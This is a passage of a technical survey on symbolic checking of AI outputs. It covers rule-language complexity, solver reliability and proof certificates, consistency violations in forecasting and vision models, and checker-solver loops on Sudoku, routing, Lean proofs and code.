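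| Linear arithmetic | Sums, differences and limits | Completion: polynomial for a list of inequalities over real numbers; NP-complete with whole numbers or either-or conditions (rules and data) | Deadlines, budgets |
| Nonlinear integer arithmetic | Products of unknown whole numbers | Complete output: polynomial (rules and data); completion: undecidable, even for some fixed rules | Program verification |
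| Linear temporal logic | "Always", "eventually" and "until" | Finished run: polynomial; entailment: PSPACE-complete (both for rules and data) | Plans, monitoring of agents |
| First-order logic | "Every" and "some", with arbitrary relations | Complete finite output: polynomial (fixed rules), PSPACE-complete (rules and data); entailment: undecidable, even for some fixed rules | Mathematics, general policies |

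For many rule languages, testing a complete output is much faster than the other tasks. Nonlinear integer arithmetic is an extreme case. If a model proposes integers for x, y and z, a program can easily check whether x³ + y³ + z³ = 42. But no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary polynomial equation with integer coefficients has an integer solution.

Recursive rules can also be ambiguous. Suppose that someone is trusted exactly when a trusted person vouches for them, and only Alice vouches for Alice. A checker that starts with nobody trusted and adds only the people the rule requires never marks Alice as trusted, while one that starts with everybody trusted and removes only the people who fail the rule keeps her. Both methods run in polynomial time when a rule never depends on its own negation. Under a third reading, the data passes if any self-consistent assignment of trust meets the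 requirements, and searching for such an assignment makes validation NP-complete.

The SHACL standard does not specify a reading. Ahmetaj and colleagues tested five SHACL validators and three for a related language, ShEx, on small recursive examples. All eight accepted a case with the same structure as Alice's. Across all the tests that distinguish the readings, the ShEx validators matched the "start with everybody" reading that their standard prescribes. Four SHACL validators matched the third reading, which takes more computation, apart from some errors and timeouts, and the fifth matched none of the readings. The tests had at most five nodes and edges, and they cannot prove which reading a program follows in general. They show that two validators can disagree about the same data and rules, so a claim that a recursive checker is sound must specify which reading it assumes.

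Combining inference with checking can also take more time. In the student example from Motik and colleagues, a reasoner first infers who is a person and then checks for missing numbers. *Reasoning with the core chase* (2025) studies this kind of validation for SHACL constraints combined with one moderately expressive ontology language. It shows that validation takes polynomial time when the set of rules is fixed, but exponential time when the rules and data grow together. Testing consistency in that ontology language already has the same complexity, so adding SHACL constraints does not move the problem into a harder class.

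Checking the rules themselves can be harder than checking an output against them. *Satisfiability and Containment of Recursive SHACL* proves that no algorithm can decide, for every rule set in full SHACL, whether the rules contradict one another. It also proves that no algorithm can always decide whether one set of SHACL conditions implies another, which an engineer might want to know after editing a policy. Both questions are decidable for some restricted versions of the language.

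### One refund rule at three levels

Consider a shop's policy: a customer can get a refund up to 30 days after delivery, or up to 90 days if the item is faulty, and the shop never refunds the same item twice. In propositional logic, the part about time becomes

Refund → (Within30 or (Faulty and Within90)).

This version leaves out the dates, so another component must count the days and set Within30 and Within90, and the checker cannot correct its mistakes. If a language model sets Within90 to yes for a faulty item returned after 95 days, the checker approves the refund. The checker also accepts an output with Within30 set to yes and Within90 set to no, unless the designer adds a rule that Within30 implies Within90.

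With linear arithmetic, the checker can subtract the dates itself. Let d be the day of the request minus the day of delivery:

Refund → (0 ≤ d ≤ 30 or (Faulty and 0 ≤ d ≤ 90)).

The checker now rejects the refund after 95 days, but the formula covers only one request. If a customer asks for a refund on the same kettle on day 5 and again on day 12, both requests pass. The designer could write a separate condition for every pair of refunds. However, 1,000 refunds would need 499,500 conditions, and the list would grow with every new refund.

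First-order logic covers refunds in general. With arithmetic added, the time limit can start with "for every refund r", and the ban on double refunds becomes

for all refunds r and s: if item(r) = item(s), then r = s.

At this level, the designer is no longer guaranteed an answer to every question about the policy. A solver may handle these particular sentences quickly, but first-order logic with arithmetic is undecidable, so the solver could run forever on some other question. Checking a finished list of refunds is still easy, since a program only has to go through the list. A shop that wants to check its records, rather than prove theorems about its policy, can therefore use the most expressive version with little slowdown.

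### Keeping the cost under control

The most direct way to keep checking fast is to restrict the language. In *Resource-Aware Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Local Small Language Models*, Ramírez and Alvarez (2026) did this for models that run on a consumer's own computer. The model translates an ordering puzzle into a finite list of named things, with optional types, and constraints on their order. A constraint can put x before y, fix x at position n, or put everything of one type before everything of another. If there are two data steps and three training steps, "data before training" expands into six constraints on pairs of steps. This expansion always ends because the language has no function symbols and cannot refer to objects outside the list. Ramírez and Alvarez also expected a small model to write this language more reliably than full first-order logic.

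The system returns "unsat" when no order satisfies the constraints. It abstains by returning "invalid" when a constraint mentions an unknown name or something else that the language doesn't support. When the constraints can be satisfied, the system answers with whichever order the solver finds. If several orders are possible, that answer is consistent with the constraints but not entailed by them. A second query that excludes the first order would show whether another exists.

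A checker can be sound and complete and still finish in predictable time if its rule language is restricted, but people can't write some rules in such a language. Doyle and Patil objected to Levesque and Brachman that severe restrictions make a supposedly general system useless for many applications, and that worst-case speed is a poor measure of its value. The objection matters for checkers because an output can break a rule that the language can't express, and the checker won't report it.

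Forcing an open-ended problem into a finite language can also make a checker unsound. The reasoning engine in VERUS-LM needs a complete list of the members of every type, so Callewaert and colleagues add one "unknown" member to stand for anything the text does not name. With only one unknown customer, for example, the engine would conclude that any two unnamed customers are the same person. They concede that the workaround is not theoretically correct, although it gave the right results in their experiments.

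Knowledge compilation keeps the rules as they are and moves the work to an earlier stage. A program translates them once into a form that makes later questions fast, which pays off when the same rules apply to thousands of outputs. For the three meeting rules, the compiled form is

director absent, and either (A morning, B afternoon, C morning) or (A afternoon, B morning, C afternoon).

In this form, no symbol appears in more than one part of the same "and". Darwiche and Marquis call this property decomposability. It makes completion easy to test because the parts of an "and" cannot conflict. The whole can therefore be satisfied exactly when each part can. If the model reports that the director will attend, the condition "director absent" becomes false and the checker can reject the output at once. Without decomposability, testing each part separately is not enough, because "A" and "not A"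 can each be satisfied, but not together.

The simplest compiled form is a list of all acceptable outputs, which for ROAD-R would have about 5 million entries. Darwiche and Marquis also describe more compact forms, which are circuits whose branches can share parts. If the alternatives in every "or" also exclude one another, a program can quickly count the acceptable outputs or compute the probability that independent labels satisfy the rules. An ordered decision diagram, which tests the symbols in a fixed order, can be larger, but it lets an engineer quickly check whether two versions of a rule set accept the same outputs.

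Darwiche and Marquis cite a proof that some propositional rules have no reasonably small compiled form that makes entailment of clauses easy to check, unless a widely held assumption of complexity theory is false. Marra and colleagues warn that circuits can grow exponentially, which may make compilation too slow or cause it to run out of memory. If compilation succeeds and the translation is exact, the checker remains sound and complete. However, the compiled form may be unreadable, so people need to keep the original rules for inspection. The compiler is also another program that could contain bugs.

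A checker can also save time by running fast tests before slow ones. It might first confirm that all names and types are valid, then substitute known values into the rules, and call a solver only for what remains. Levesque and Brachman describe an early such system, KRYPTON, which combined a general theorem prover with a much faster specialized reasoner for comparing descriptions.

Suppose a fast test takes a millisecond, the solver takes two seconds, and the fast test rejects 300 of 1,000 outputs. The total time falls from 2,000 seconds to 1,401. The saving is limited because every output that passes the fast test still needs the solver. The checker stays sound as long as the fast test can only reject an output or pass it to the solver. It also stays complete if each early rejection is based on a rule the output breaks. It can become unsound if the fast test is allowed to approve outputs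 by itself, for instance because they contain the right keywords.

When none of this is enough, the checker can stop after a time limit and abstain. It stays sound as long as the surrounding system does not treat an abstention as an approval, but it becomes incomplete, because it no longer approves some correct outputs. Levesque and Brachman considered this kind of error much less serious than answering yes when the answer is no. They still called the time limit a "pseudo-solution", because the verdict then depends on how powerful the solver is as well as on the rules, so a new version of the solver or a slower computer could change the result.

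They suggested that a program that runs out of time could assume the claim is independent of the stored facts and answer "unknown". A checker that did this would give the same answer for a timeout, which shows nothing about the claim, as for an open verdict, which establishes that the claim is independent of the stored facts. A user can respond to an open verdict by supplying another fact, but a timeout may call for more computing time or simpler rules.

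Some programs can give a useful partial answer when time runs out. Marra and colleagues describe methods that calculate certified lower and upper bounds on a probability and tighten them as they run. If a designer accepts at most a 1% risk that an output breaks a rule, the checker can stop and approve the output when the upper bound is 0.4%. If time runs out with the bounds at 0.2% and 3%, the checker must abstain.

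### Trusting the solver

The guarantees of a symbolic check depend on the solver working correctly. Z3 and cvc5, two widely used SMT solvers, still contain bugs. Researchers look for these bugs by fuzzing, or running the solvers on many automatically generated inputs. In a six-month campaign reported in *Typed Template Fuzzing* (2026), developers confirmed 19 previously unknown bugs in cvc5 and 18 in Z3. In one case, Z3 reported that a formula mixing whole-number arithmetic with a cosine could be satisfied, but the assignment it produced did not satisfy the formula.

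Most of the solver bugs reported in *Once4All* (2025) did not lead to a wrong verdict. Of the 45 bugs, 43 of which were confirmed, 35 made a solver crash, six produced invalid assignments and four were soundness bugs. Three of the bugs in Z3 had gone unnoticed for more than six years. These counts don't show how often a solver errs in ordinary use, because fuzzers look for unusual formulas, such as ones with a cosine, which a refund rule is unlikely to contain.

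Crashes and endless loops reduce completeness if the system treats them as abstentions, but they can also create security risks. *ELFuzz* (2025) found five bugs in cvc5, including two that sent the solver into an endless loop. Another involved the text of an error message and might let an attacker run commands on the computer. A checker's input comes partly from a language model, which may repeat text from a hostile user. Engineers should therefore run the solver in an isolated process with limits on its time and memory.

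Certificates reduce the need to trust the solver's results. If the solver reports that a formula can be satisfied, a simple program can check the solver's assignment by substituting it into the formula, as long as the formula has no "for every" statements that need further reasoning. This check would have caught Z3's error with the cosine.

If the solver reports that a formula cannot be satisfied, the certificate has to be a proof. In propositional logic, many proofs use resolution, a rule that combines two clauses. For example, it derives "B or C" from "A or B" and "not A or C", since A must be either true or false. The proof ends when it derives a contradiction. For linear inequalities over real numbers, a certificate can be a list of multipliers, one for each inequality. Suppose a refund requires d ≤ 30 but the dates give d ≥ 35. With both multipliers equal to 1, adding d ≤ 30 to −d ≤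 −35 gives 0 ≤ −5, which is false, so the two conditions cannot both hold.

A proof checker only has to verify each step, so it can be far smaller than the solver that searched for the proof. Researchers have formally proved some proof checkers correct. If the checker rejects a proof, the system should abstain, because a faulty proof does not show that the claim is false.

If a checker approves any *consistent* output, the solver can support each approval with a satisfying assignment, which is easy to verify. If it approves only *entailed* claims, each approval needs a proof that rules out the claim's negation, and these proofs can be enormous.

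A proof that a problem has no solution can be much larger than a solution. In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek asked whether the whole numbers from 1 to n can be coloured red and blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour. This is possible up to 7,824, and a list of colours that proves it fits in less than a kilobyte, but their proof that it is impossible up to 7,825 took up nearly 200 terabytes. Heule's later proof about a similar colouring problem took up two petabytes.

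Everyday policy checks involve small searches, so their proofs are usually manageable. But Armin Haken showed in 1985 that some simple families of formulas need exponentially long resolution proofs. One example is the statement that n + 1 pigeons cannot each have their own hole if there are only n holes. Stronger proof rules give short proofs of that fact, but most researchers doubt that any proof system has short proofs for every unsatisfiable formula. A checker that requires certificates must therefore limit their size as well as the solver's time, and abstain when a proof exceeds the size limit.

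## How often trained models break known rules

Researchers measure how often a trained model breaks known rules by running it on many inputs, checking its outputs against the rules, and counting the violations. This requires no correct answers, so it works even for forecasts of events that have not happened yet. Researchers still need correct answers to tell whether the violations are real errors. The count also leaves out errors that break no rule.

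### Video and sensor models

Giunchiglia and colleagues applied their 243 ROAD-R rules to six video models. The data came from 22 driving videos of about eight minutes each, and each output gave the labels for one boxed object. The team tried cut-offs from 0.1 to 0.9 for counting a label as a "yes". At every cut-off, more than 90% of the outputs broke at least one rule, and at 0.9 the figure reached 99%. At a cut-off of 0.5, every model labelled at least one traffic light both red and green.

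The team kept only rules that every human-labelled box satisfies, so an output that breaks one must differ from the human labels somewhere. Many of the violations were probably missing labels rather than contradictions such as a light that is both red and green. The typical output broke about two rules, and an output with every label off breaks exactly two. One requires each box to contain an agent, such as a car or a traffic light, and the other requires each box to have a location unless it contains a traffic light. A model that rarely switches these labels on will therefore break a rule on nearly every box.

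The violation rate was also a poor guide to accuracy. The RCGRU model scored 30.8 out of 100 on a standard measure of detection accuracy and the simpler C2D model scored 27.6, yet RCGRU broke rules more often. Giunchiglia and colleagues then used a solver to change labels until every rule held. When the solver changed as few labels as possible, accuracy fell for all six models, by up to 0.4 points. When it prioritised changing the labels on which the model was least reliable, accuracy never fell, but any gain was below 0.2 points. These effects were small partly because the accuracy measure depends on how detections are ranked across all cut-offs, while the repair applies at only one. Penalising violations during training usually improved accuracy with the right penalty, but it did not significantly reduce the number of outputs that broke a rule.

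These results are now mainly of historical interest. The models were weak by current standards, so the 90% figure is poor evidence about newer vision systems.

In *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020) wrote short programs, each to detect one kind of error that developers had already noticed. One program flags a car that disappears from a video and soon reappears. Another flags three vehicle boxes that overlap heavily, and a third compares a camera model's detections with those from LIDAR, a laser scanner. For heart recordings, a program flags a diagnosis that changes and then changes back within 30 seconds. These rules are fixed but less strict than those in ROAD-R, since a car can really disappear for a moment behind a lorry.

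The team inspected 50 randomly chosen alarms from each of six such programs. Between 88% and 100% of the alarms caught real model errors. In traffic video, some of the errors were in detections around the 94th percentile of the model's confidence. A monitor that flagged only low-confidence detections would have missed them.

The high precision is less surprising because the developers wrote the rules for errors they had already seen. The sample also contained only alarms, so it can't be used to estimate how many errors raised no alarm. A program that raised one correct alarm in a year would have 100% precision, however many errors it missed. A program comparing the colour and infrared detectors that Leiva, Ma and colleagues tested would also have raised almost no alarms, although even the better detector made many errors.

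### Forecasts that contradict one another

People also ask language models how likely future events are. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) put related questions to a model in separate queries and tested the answers against ten rules of probability. They built 500 groups of related questions for each rule, using questions from forecasting platforms and news articles. They tested forecasters based on eight models from 2024, except that o1-preview received only 50 groups per rule because of its cost. The rules and the arithmetic are fixed, but GPT-4o wrote the related questions and another model call checked that they were related as intended, so some apparent violations may come from badly written questions.

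To measure a violation, Paleka and colleagues treat the forecasts as prices and calculate the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.5 to "it will rain tomorrow" and 0.6 to "it will not rain tomorrow". In their assumed market, a bettor who moves a price from p to q earns log(q/p) dollars if the event happens and log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) dollars if it doesn't. The bettor does best by changing 0.5 to about 0.45 and 0.6 to about 0.55. If it rains, the bettor loses 10.6 cents on the first question and gains 11.7 cents on the second. If it stays dry, the bettor gains 9.6 cents on the first and loses 8.6 cents on the second. Either way, the profit is about one cent.

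For forecasts a and b of an event and its negation, the guaranteed profit is

−2 log(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

The measure is zero when a and b sum to one. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.51 allow a profit of only 0.0001, which is small enough to ignore as noise. The measure is stricter when forecasts are close to 0 or 1. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 miss a sum of one by 0.1, as do forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01, but the second pair allows a profit of 0.057, more than five times as much as the first.

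Paleka and colleagues counted a violation when the guaranteed profit was at least 0.01. The table shows how often o1-mini, an early reasoning model, broke each rule, and how the size of the violations correlated with the Brier score. The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecasts and outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, so a positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters were also less accurate. Each pair of figures gives the result for platform questions, then for news questions. F is the forecast. The last column, derived from the formulas, shows whether a forecaster that always answers 50% would pass.

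| Rule | What must hold | Violations by o1-mini | Correlation with Brier score | Always 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | F(A) + F(not A) = 1 | 58% / 52% | 0.60 / −0.36 | passes |
| Paraphrase | F(A) = F(B) if A and B mean the same | 56% / 53% | 0.57 / 0.13 | passes |
| Consequence | F(A) ≤ F(B) if A implies B | 27% / 18% | 0.51 / 0.21 | passes |
| And | F(A and B) is at most the smaller of F(A) and F(B), and at least F(A) + F(B) − 1 | 24% / 23% | 0.68 / 0.54 | passes |
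| Or | F(A or B) is at least the larger of F(A) and F(B), and at most F(A) + F(B) | 48% / 48% | 0.14 / −0.24 | passes |
| And-or | F(A) + F(B) = F(A or B) + F(A and B) | 65% / 57% | 0.20 / 0.02 | passes |
| But | F(A or B) = F(A) + F(B and not A) | 60% / 63% | 0.20 / 0.63 | fails |
| Conditional | F(A) × F(B given A) = F(A and B) | 41% / 66% | 0.92 / 0.71 | fails |
| Chained conditional | F(A) × F(B given A) × F(C given A and B) = F(A and B and C) | 30% / 54% | 0.78 / 0.75 | fails |
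| Expected evidence | F(A) = F(A given B) × F(B) + F(A given not B) × F(not B) | 47% / 45% | 0.20 / −0.11 | passes |

For all ten rules combined, the correlation was 0.62 on platform questions and 0.49 on news questions. These figures compare whole forecasters, so they don't show that a particular inconsistent answer is more likely to be wrong. Part of the correlation may exist because stronger models do better at both tasks. The forecasters' error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, correlated with the same Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, not much lower.

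A forecaster that always answers 50% passes seven of the ten rules despite knowing nothing about the world. On the news questions, the three rules it fails had the highest correlations with accuracy. With so few forecasters this could be chance, but it makes sense that a rule is more informative about a forecaster if a lazy strategy cannot satisfy it.

### Newer models and the way researchers ask

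*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) avoids badly written questions by having a program construct the events. The program divides the next day's return on a stock into four ranges and asks about all 14 events that these ranges can form, excluding the impossible and the certain one. In one case, a model gave two neighbouring ranges probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833, but gave the combined range 0.8167 instead of their sum, 0.7833. At those prices, a bettor who buys a third of a unit of the bet on each separate range and sells a third of a unit of the bet on the combined range makes a profit of 0.011, whatever the stock does.

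Across 15 models tested on 100 combinations of stock and date, the average guaranteed profit per unit staked ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Even the most consistent model allowed a guaranteed profit of at least 0.001 in 48 of the 100 cases, 20 times more than rounding could explain. The models' ranking by consistency closely matched their ranking by Brier score, with a rank correlation of 0.91. However, the Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, and some of the models may have seen the actual returns in training.

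The wording of a request can change the violation rate considerably. Andrews and Sarkar found that GPT-OSS-120B became less consistent when the user mentioned having had coffee that morning, and much less consistent when the user guessed a probability of "around 70%". Asking about all 14 events in one query removed nearly all the inconsistency. Such differences may explain why *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most models already handled mutually exclusive and nested outcomes correctly.

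The size of a measured violation also depends on how the probability is extracted. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports that Qwen3.8-27B violated the negation rule by 0.293 when researchers read the probability from its first output token, but by 0.122 when the model stated a number. A model can also do well on one rule and badly on another. In *OptimismBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 never gave "A and B" a higher probability than A in 50 items, but in 29% of cases it broke a rule that a predicted effect should change in only one direction as the dose increases. That rule depends on facts about the world as well as on probability theory, so a violation is weaker evidence of an error.

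### Factual claims and learned judges of conflict

Fact-checking questions often have yes-or-no answers, which a program can compare with a truth table. For example, a model that accepts two statements separately must also accept them joined by "and". *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025), a survey, describes an ICLR 2025 paper in which Ghosh and colleagues applied such rules to "and", "or" and "if". They built three test sets from knowledge graphs (databases of linked facts) and found that widely used models were often inconsistent on complex queries. They then fine-tuned models with facts from the graphs to make them more consistent.

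This kind of test checks whether a model's answers are consistent with each other, not whether they are true. A model that accepts both "Sydney is in Australia" and "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is consistent only if it also accepts the false statement "Sydney is in Australia and is its capital." With a knowledge graph, a program can also look up each fact and catch the error, if the graph contains Australia's capital.

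Some systems use a trained model to decide whether two free-text sentences conflict, because free text has no ready-made truth table. ConCoRD, the system in *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (2022), uses natural language inference models to estimate whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, then re-ranks a language model's answers using those estimates. BeliefBank, an earlier system, also tries to make a model's answers agree, but it does not need a trained model to detect conflicts. *Enriching a Model's Notion of Belief using a Persistent Memory* (2021), an early draft of the BeliefBank paper, describes a constraint solver that flips stored answers that conflict strongly with others. The system then asks the model again, with related answers as context.

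With a learned judge, the measured conflict rate includes the judge's own errors, which can add up quickly when it compares many pairs. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (2026) lists a common baseline that runs an NLI model on every pair of claims and removes any claim involved in a contradiction. A set of 100 claims has 4,950 pairs, so a judge that wrongly reports a conflict in 1% of them produces about 50 false conflicts even when all the claims are compatible. Learned judges are still used for fact-checking. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026), for example, prompts a model to argue once assuming a claim is true and once assuming it is false, then uses an NLI model to score how far the arguments contradict each other.

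### Whether more consistent means more accurate

Forecasts that follow the rules can still be less accurate than forecasts that break them. A forecaster who is certain that tomorrow will bring both rain and a rail strike gives a probability of 1 to rain, to the strike, to both and to either, and 0 to "no rain" and "no strike". She can satisfy all ten rules in the table, and no bettor can guarantee a profit against her. If the day is dry and the trains run, her Brier score is 1, the worst possible. Another forecaster gives 0.10 to rain and 0.97 to no rain. He breaks the negation rule, and a bettor can guarantee a profit of about 0.02 against him, but on the same dry day his Brier score on those two questions is about 0.005. Andrews and Sarkar make the same point with a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%.

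Inconsistency can still be a useful sign that a particular answer may be wrong. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested seven models on problems with exactly known probabilities, such as whether a report is true when its source may be careful or careless. He asked each model for the probability directly and then, in separate queries, for the figures needed to compute it case by case. The direct answer should match the computed one under the expected-evidence rule. The average gap was less than two percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Within every model, larger gaps tended to accompany larger errors, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. This is partly arithmetic, because if two figures that should be equal are far apart, at least one must be far from the truth.

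Potash knew the right answers, so he could also measure the errors that the rule missed. Even where the two figures nearly agreed, the models' direct answers were wrong by an average of 0.21 to 0.41 in log-odds (the logarithm of p/(1 − p)), or roughly 5 to 10 percentage points for a probability near 50%. The two figures can agree and still be wrong because both rest on the same misreading of the evidence.

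Making a group of related forecasts consistent can slightly improve their average accuracy while making one of them worse. For example, moving forecasts of 0.5 for rain and 0.6 for no rain to the nearest consistent pair, 0.45 and 0.55, lowers their average Brier score by 0.0025 whether or not it rains. But if it rains, the squared error of the rain forecast rises from 0.25 to about 0.30, so a user who asked only about rain would have been better off with the original forecast.

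Paleka and colleagues repaired forecasts from GPT-4o-mini in a similar way. The forecasts became more consistent on the rules used for the repair, but neither accuracy nor consistency on other rules improved reliably. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), reinforcement learning on forecasting questions reduced a model's violations, as measured by guaranteed profit, by 15% overall but increased its violations of the negation rule by 46%.

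In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) compared several ways to repair inconsistent forecasts on 1,587 questions that GPT-5.1 had answered using a news search. Two methods removed every violation: adjusting the forecasts mathematically, which improved the Brier score by 2.8%, and asking a language model to reconcile them, which made it 4.0% worse. Averaging ten runs of the original forecaster removed only about half of the inconsistency but improved the score by 6.6%.

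The most accurate method was a smaller model that Yuan and colleagues trained to read the reasoning behind all the related forecasts and revise them together. It improved the Brier score by 9.3% and removed between 82% and 90% of the inconsistency, depending on the rule. Without the reasoning, the score improved by only 2.7%, so most of the gain in accuracy came from the evidence behind the forecasts and not from the rules alone.

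## Experiments on puzzles, plans and proofs

A proper Sudoku puzzle has only one solution, so any full grid that obeys the rules and keeps the given digits is correct. A set of forecasts, by contrast, can obey every rule of probability and still be wrong. Routes, plans and formal proofs also have explicit conditions that a program can read without translating any prose, so symbolic checking should work on these tasks if it works on any.

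### The propose, verify and fall-back loop

For all such tasks, Kong and colleagues recommend the loop of model, checker and fallback solver introduced earlier. After each rejection, the checker lists the violations, such as two 5s in the same row. The system adds this list to the model's input, and the model tries again with its weights unchanged. If every allowed attempt fails, the solver returns a valid answer or a proof that none exists.

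The loop returns an answer only if the checker approved it or the solver produced it. If the checker approves only valid answers and the solver produces only valid ones, every returned answer provably satisfies the constraints. The violation rate is then zero however bad the model is, though a worse model gives the solver more work.

The guarantee does not ensure that the system returns an answer, which would require a complete solver that finishes in time. Many problems have no such solver. Kong and colleagues suggest falling back on a "safe template" when a check times out, but a template is guaranteed to satisfy the constraints only if someone has verified that it does. The solver's answers also bypass the checker, so a solver bug could give the user an invalid answer. Checking these answers too would catch most such errors with little extra work.

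### Sudoku with fewer given digits

*Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons* (Miyato, Löwe and colleagues, 2024) provides the main evidence for the loop, using Sudoku. The networks learned from puzzles with 31 to 42 given digits. One test used 1,000 similar puzzles, and another used puzzles with 17 to 34 given digits. The table shows the percentage of puzzles each network solved completely.

| Network | Similar puzzles | Fewer given digits |
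|---|---|---|
| SATNet, which contains a trainable approximation of a logic solver | 98.3 | 3.2 |
| Ordinary transformer | 98.6 | 5.2 |
| Recurrent relational network (RRN) | 99.8 | 28.6 |
| Recurrent transformer | 100.0 | 30.3 |
| IRED, a diffusion model | 99.4 | 62.1 |
| AKOrN, built from simulated oscillators | 100.0 | 89.5 |

The rules of Sudoku are the same in both tests, so a network that had learned the rules should not fail so badly. Kong and colleagues conclude that the networks learned statistical regularities instead. That is plausible, but puzzles with fewer given digits are usually both harder and less familiar, and the comparison cannot separate the two effects.

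AKOrN needed a great deal of computation to reach its score. Running the oscillators for longer raised accuracy on the sparser puzzles from 17% to 52%. To reach 89.5%, Miyato and colleagues also ran each puzzle from 4,096 random starting points and kept the answer with the lowest "energy", a number computed from the network's internal state. Low energy tended to go with correct answers, which counts against Kong and colleagues' claim that extra computation gives no way to tell right answers from wrong ones. But energy is only a learned signal, and the answer selected by it was still wrong for about one puzzle in ten. A symbolic checker could have tested all 4,096 candidates and kept any that obeyed the rules. It would have solved at least as many puzzles as selection by energy, and it would never have accepted a wrong grid.

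Kong and colleagues say one check takes under a microsecond, while a network takes about 10 milliseconds to produce an answer. They calculate that 89.5% of the sparser puzzles could take the "fast neural path" and only 10.5% would need the solver. However, the 89.5% depends on running the network thousands of times per puzzle. Even a single run is much slower than Tdoku, a conventional program that by their figures solves the hardest puzzles in about 42 microseconds. For a Sudoku that someone has typed in, skipping the network would be more than 200 times faster. The loop makes more sense when solving is slow or when the solver cannot read the input, such as a photograph.

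The guarantee covers less when the puzzle is given as a photograph. NeurASP, another system that Kong and colleagues discuss, uses a network to read images of digits and a logic solver to fill in the grid. They report that it satisfies the constraints 100% of the time "given perceived inputs". If the network reads a 1 as a 7, the solver may find no solution, which exposes the mistake, or it may find a valid solution to the wrong puzzle. If the network read each digit correctly 99% of the time and its errors were independent, it would read all 30 given digits correctly in only 74% of puzzles.

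The checking procedure that Kong and colleagues print has a similar flaw. It checks that every row, column and box contains the digits 1 to 9, but never compares the grid with the puzzle's given digits. A model that returned the same valid grid for every puzzle would pass every time. This is easy to fix, since the checker would have to compare a few dozen cells at most.

### Routes, proofs and programs

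Kong and colleagues cite three other tasks as evidence for their loop. The original results are impressive, but they support the loop less directly than its proponents suggest.

In the routing task, a vehicle must visit 100 customers, each within a time window, by the shortest route. Bi, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Efficient Constraint Handling in Neural Solvers for Routing Problems*, tested 10,000 routing problems. A modified version of the network POMO failed to find a valid route for 38.22% of them, and a stronger network, PIP, failed on 6.96%. A system named CaR adds a second network that repairs the routes. Ten repair steps left 2.77% of problems without a valid route when CaR was based on POMO, and 0.03% when it was based on PIP. Kong and colleagues write that CaR cut the share of invalid results from 38.22% to 0.03% within ten refinement steps, but the first figure is for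 the modified POMO alone and the second is for CaR based on PIP.

The repair in CaR is learned. A hand-written formula measures how late a route is and helps choose between candidates, but no conventional solver takes over when the repair fails. The 0.03% failure rate is therefore evidence for learned repair rather than for a symbolic fallback. A final check would catch the three invalid routes in 10,000 just by adding up travel times, but finding replacements is harder. LKH-3, a leading conventional program for such problems, still failed on 0.13% after 1.4 days, while CaR took 1.4 minutes for the whole set. CaR also does worse when conditions change. When Bi and colleagues trained it on looser time windows and tested it on tight ones, it failed on 3.52% of problems even with 20 repair steps.

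For mathematical proofs, the checker is Lean, a proof assistant that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of its logic. The usual test is miniF2F, a collection of competition problems written in a formal language. One problem defines a function on the whole numbers by f(n) = n − 3 if n is at least 1,000, and f(n) = f(f(n + 5)) otherwise. The task is to prove that f(84) = 997.

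Xin, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Multi-Turn Off-Policy RL and Multi-Agent Tree Search*, built a system that searches for Lean proofs one step at a time. The model proposes a step, and Lean either carries it out and returns what remains to be proved, or reports an error. The search then continues from the most promising position. A general language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, divides hard theorems into smaller goals. The system proved 95.08% of the miniF2F test problems with this planner and 86.1% without it. Lean checks only whether the steps are valid, so it can accept proofs much longer than a mathematician would like. For f(84), the system found a proof with a single command, where another prover wrote more than 2,000 lines.

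Kong and colleagues compare the 95.08% with about 53% for a single attempt by Kimina-Prover, an earlier model. But Lean checks Kimina-Prover's proofs too, so adding a checker cannot explain the difference. Much of it comes from the number of attempts. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025) lists Kimina-Prover at 80.74% with 8,192 attempts per problem. Likewise, the larger model in *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) proved 89.8% of the problems with 32 attempts and 93.03% with 2,048. The extra attempts are useful because a sound checker such as Lean can identify a single valid proof among 2,048 attempts, which a person would otherwise have to find.

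Repeated checking can take a lot of computation. *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?* (2026) reports that Lean takes about one second to check an attempt, roughly as long as a fast prover takes to write one. Checking 64 attempts at each of 5,700 problems took about four days of processor time. Theorem proving also has no complete solver to fall back on. In *FATE* (2025), which tests provers on more advanced algebra, the best model proved 3% of the problems in the middle set within 64 attempts, and no model proved any in the hardest set. Even with Lean rejecting every faulty proof, users would have had almost no answers to these problems.

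The third task is programming. GPT-4's success rate on a set of short Python exercises rose from 80% to 91% when the Reflexion system let the model revise programs that failed tests. Kong and colleagues list the 91% as a "certified rate", which is wrong by their own standard, because a test suite is not a sound checker. For example, a function that should return a number's absolute value but returns the number unchanged will pass tests on the inputs 0, 3 and 10. In Reflexion, the model also writes the tests, so it can build the same misunderstanding into both the program and the tests.

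### Self-critique and an external checker

Developers who have no external checker often ask the language model to check its own answer. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, compared this with sound checking on four tasks, using GPT-4 and 100 problems per task:

- Game of 24 asks for an arithmetic expression that uses four given numbers and equals 24.
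- Graph colouring asks for a colour for each point in a network so that no two connected points match.
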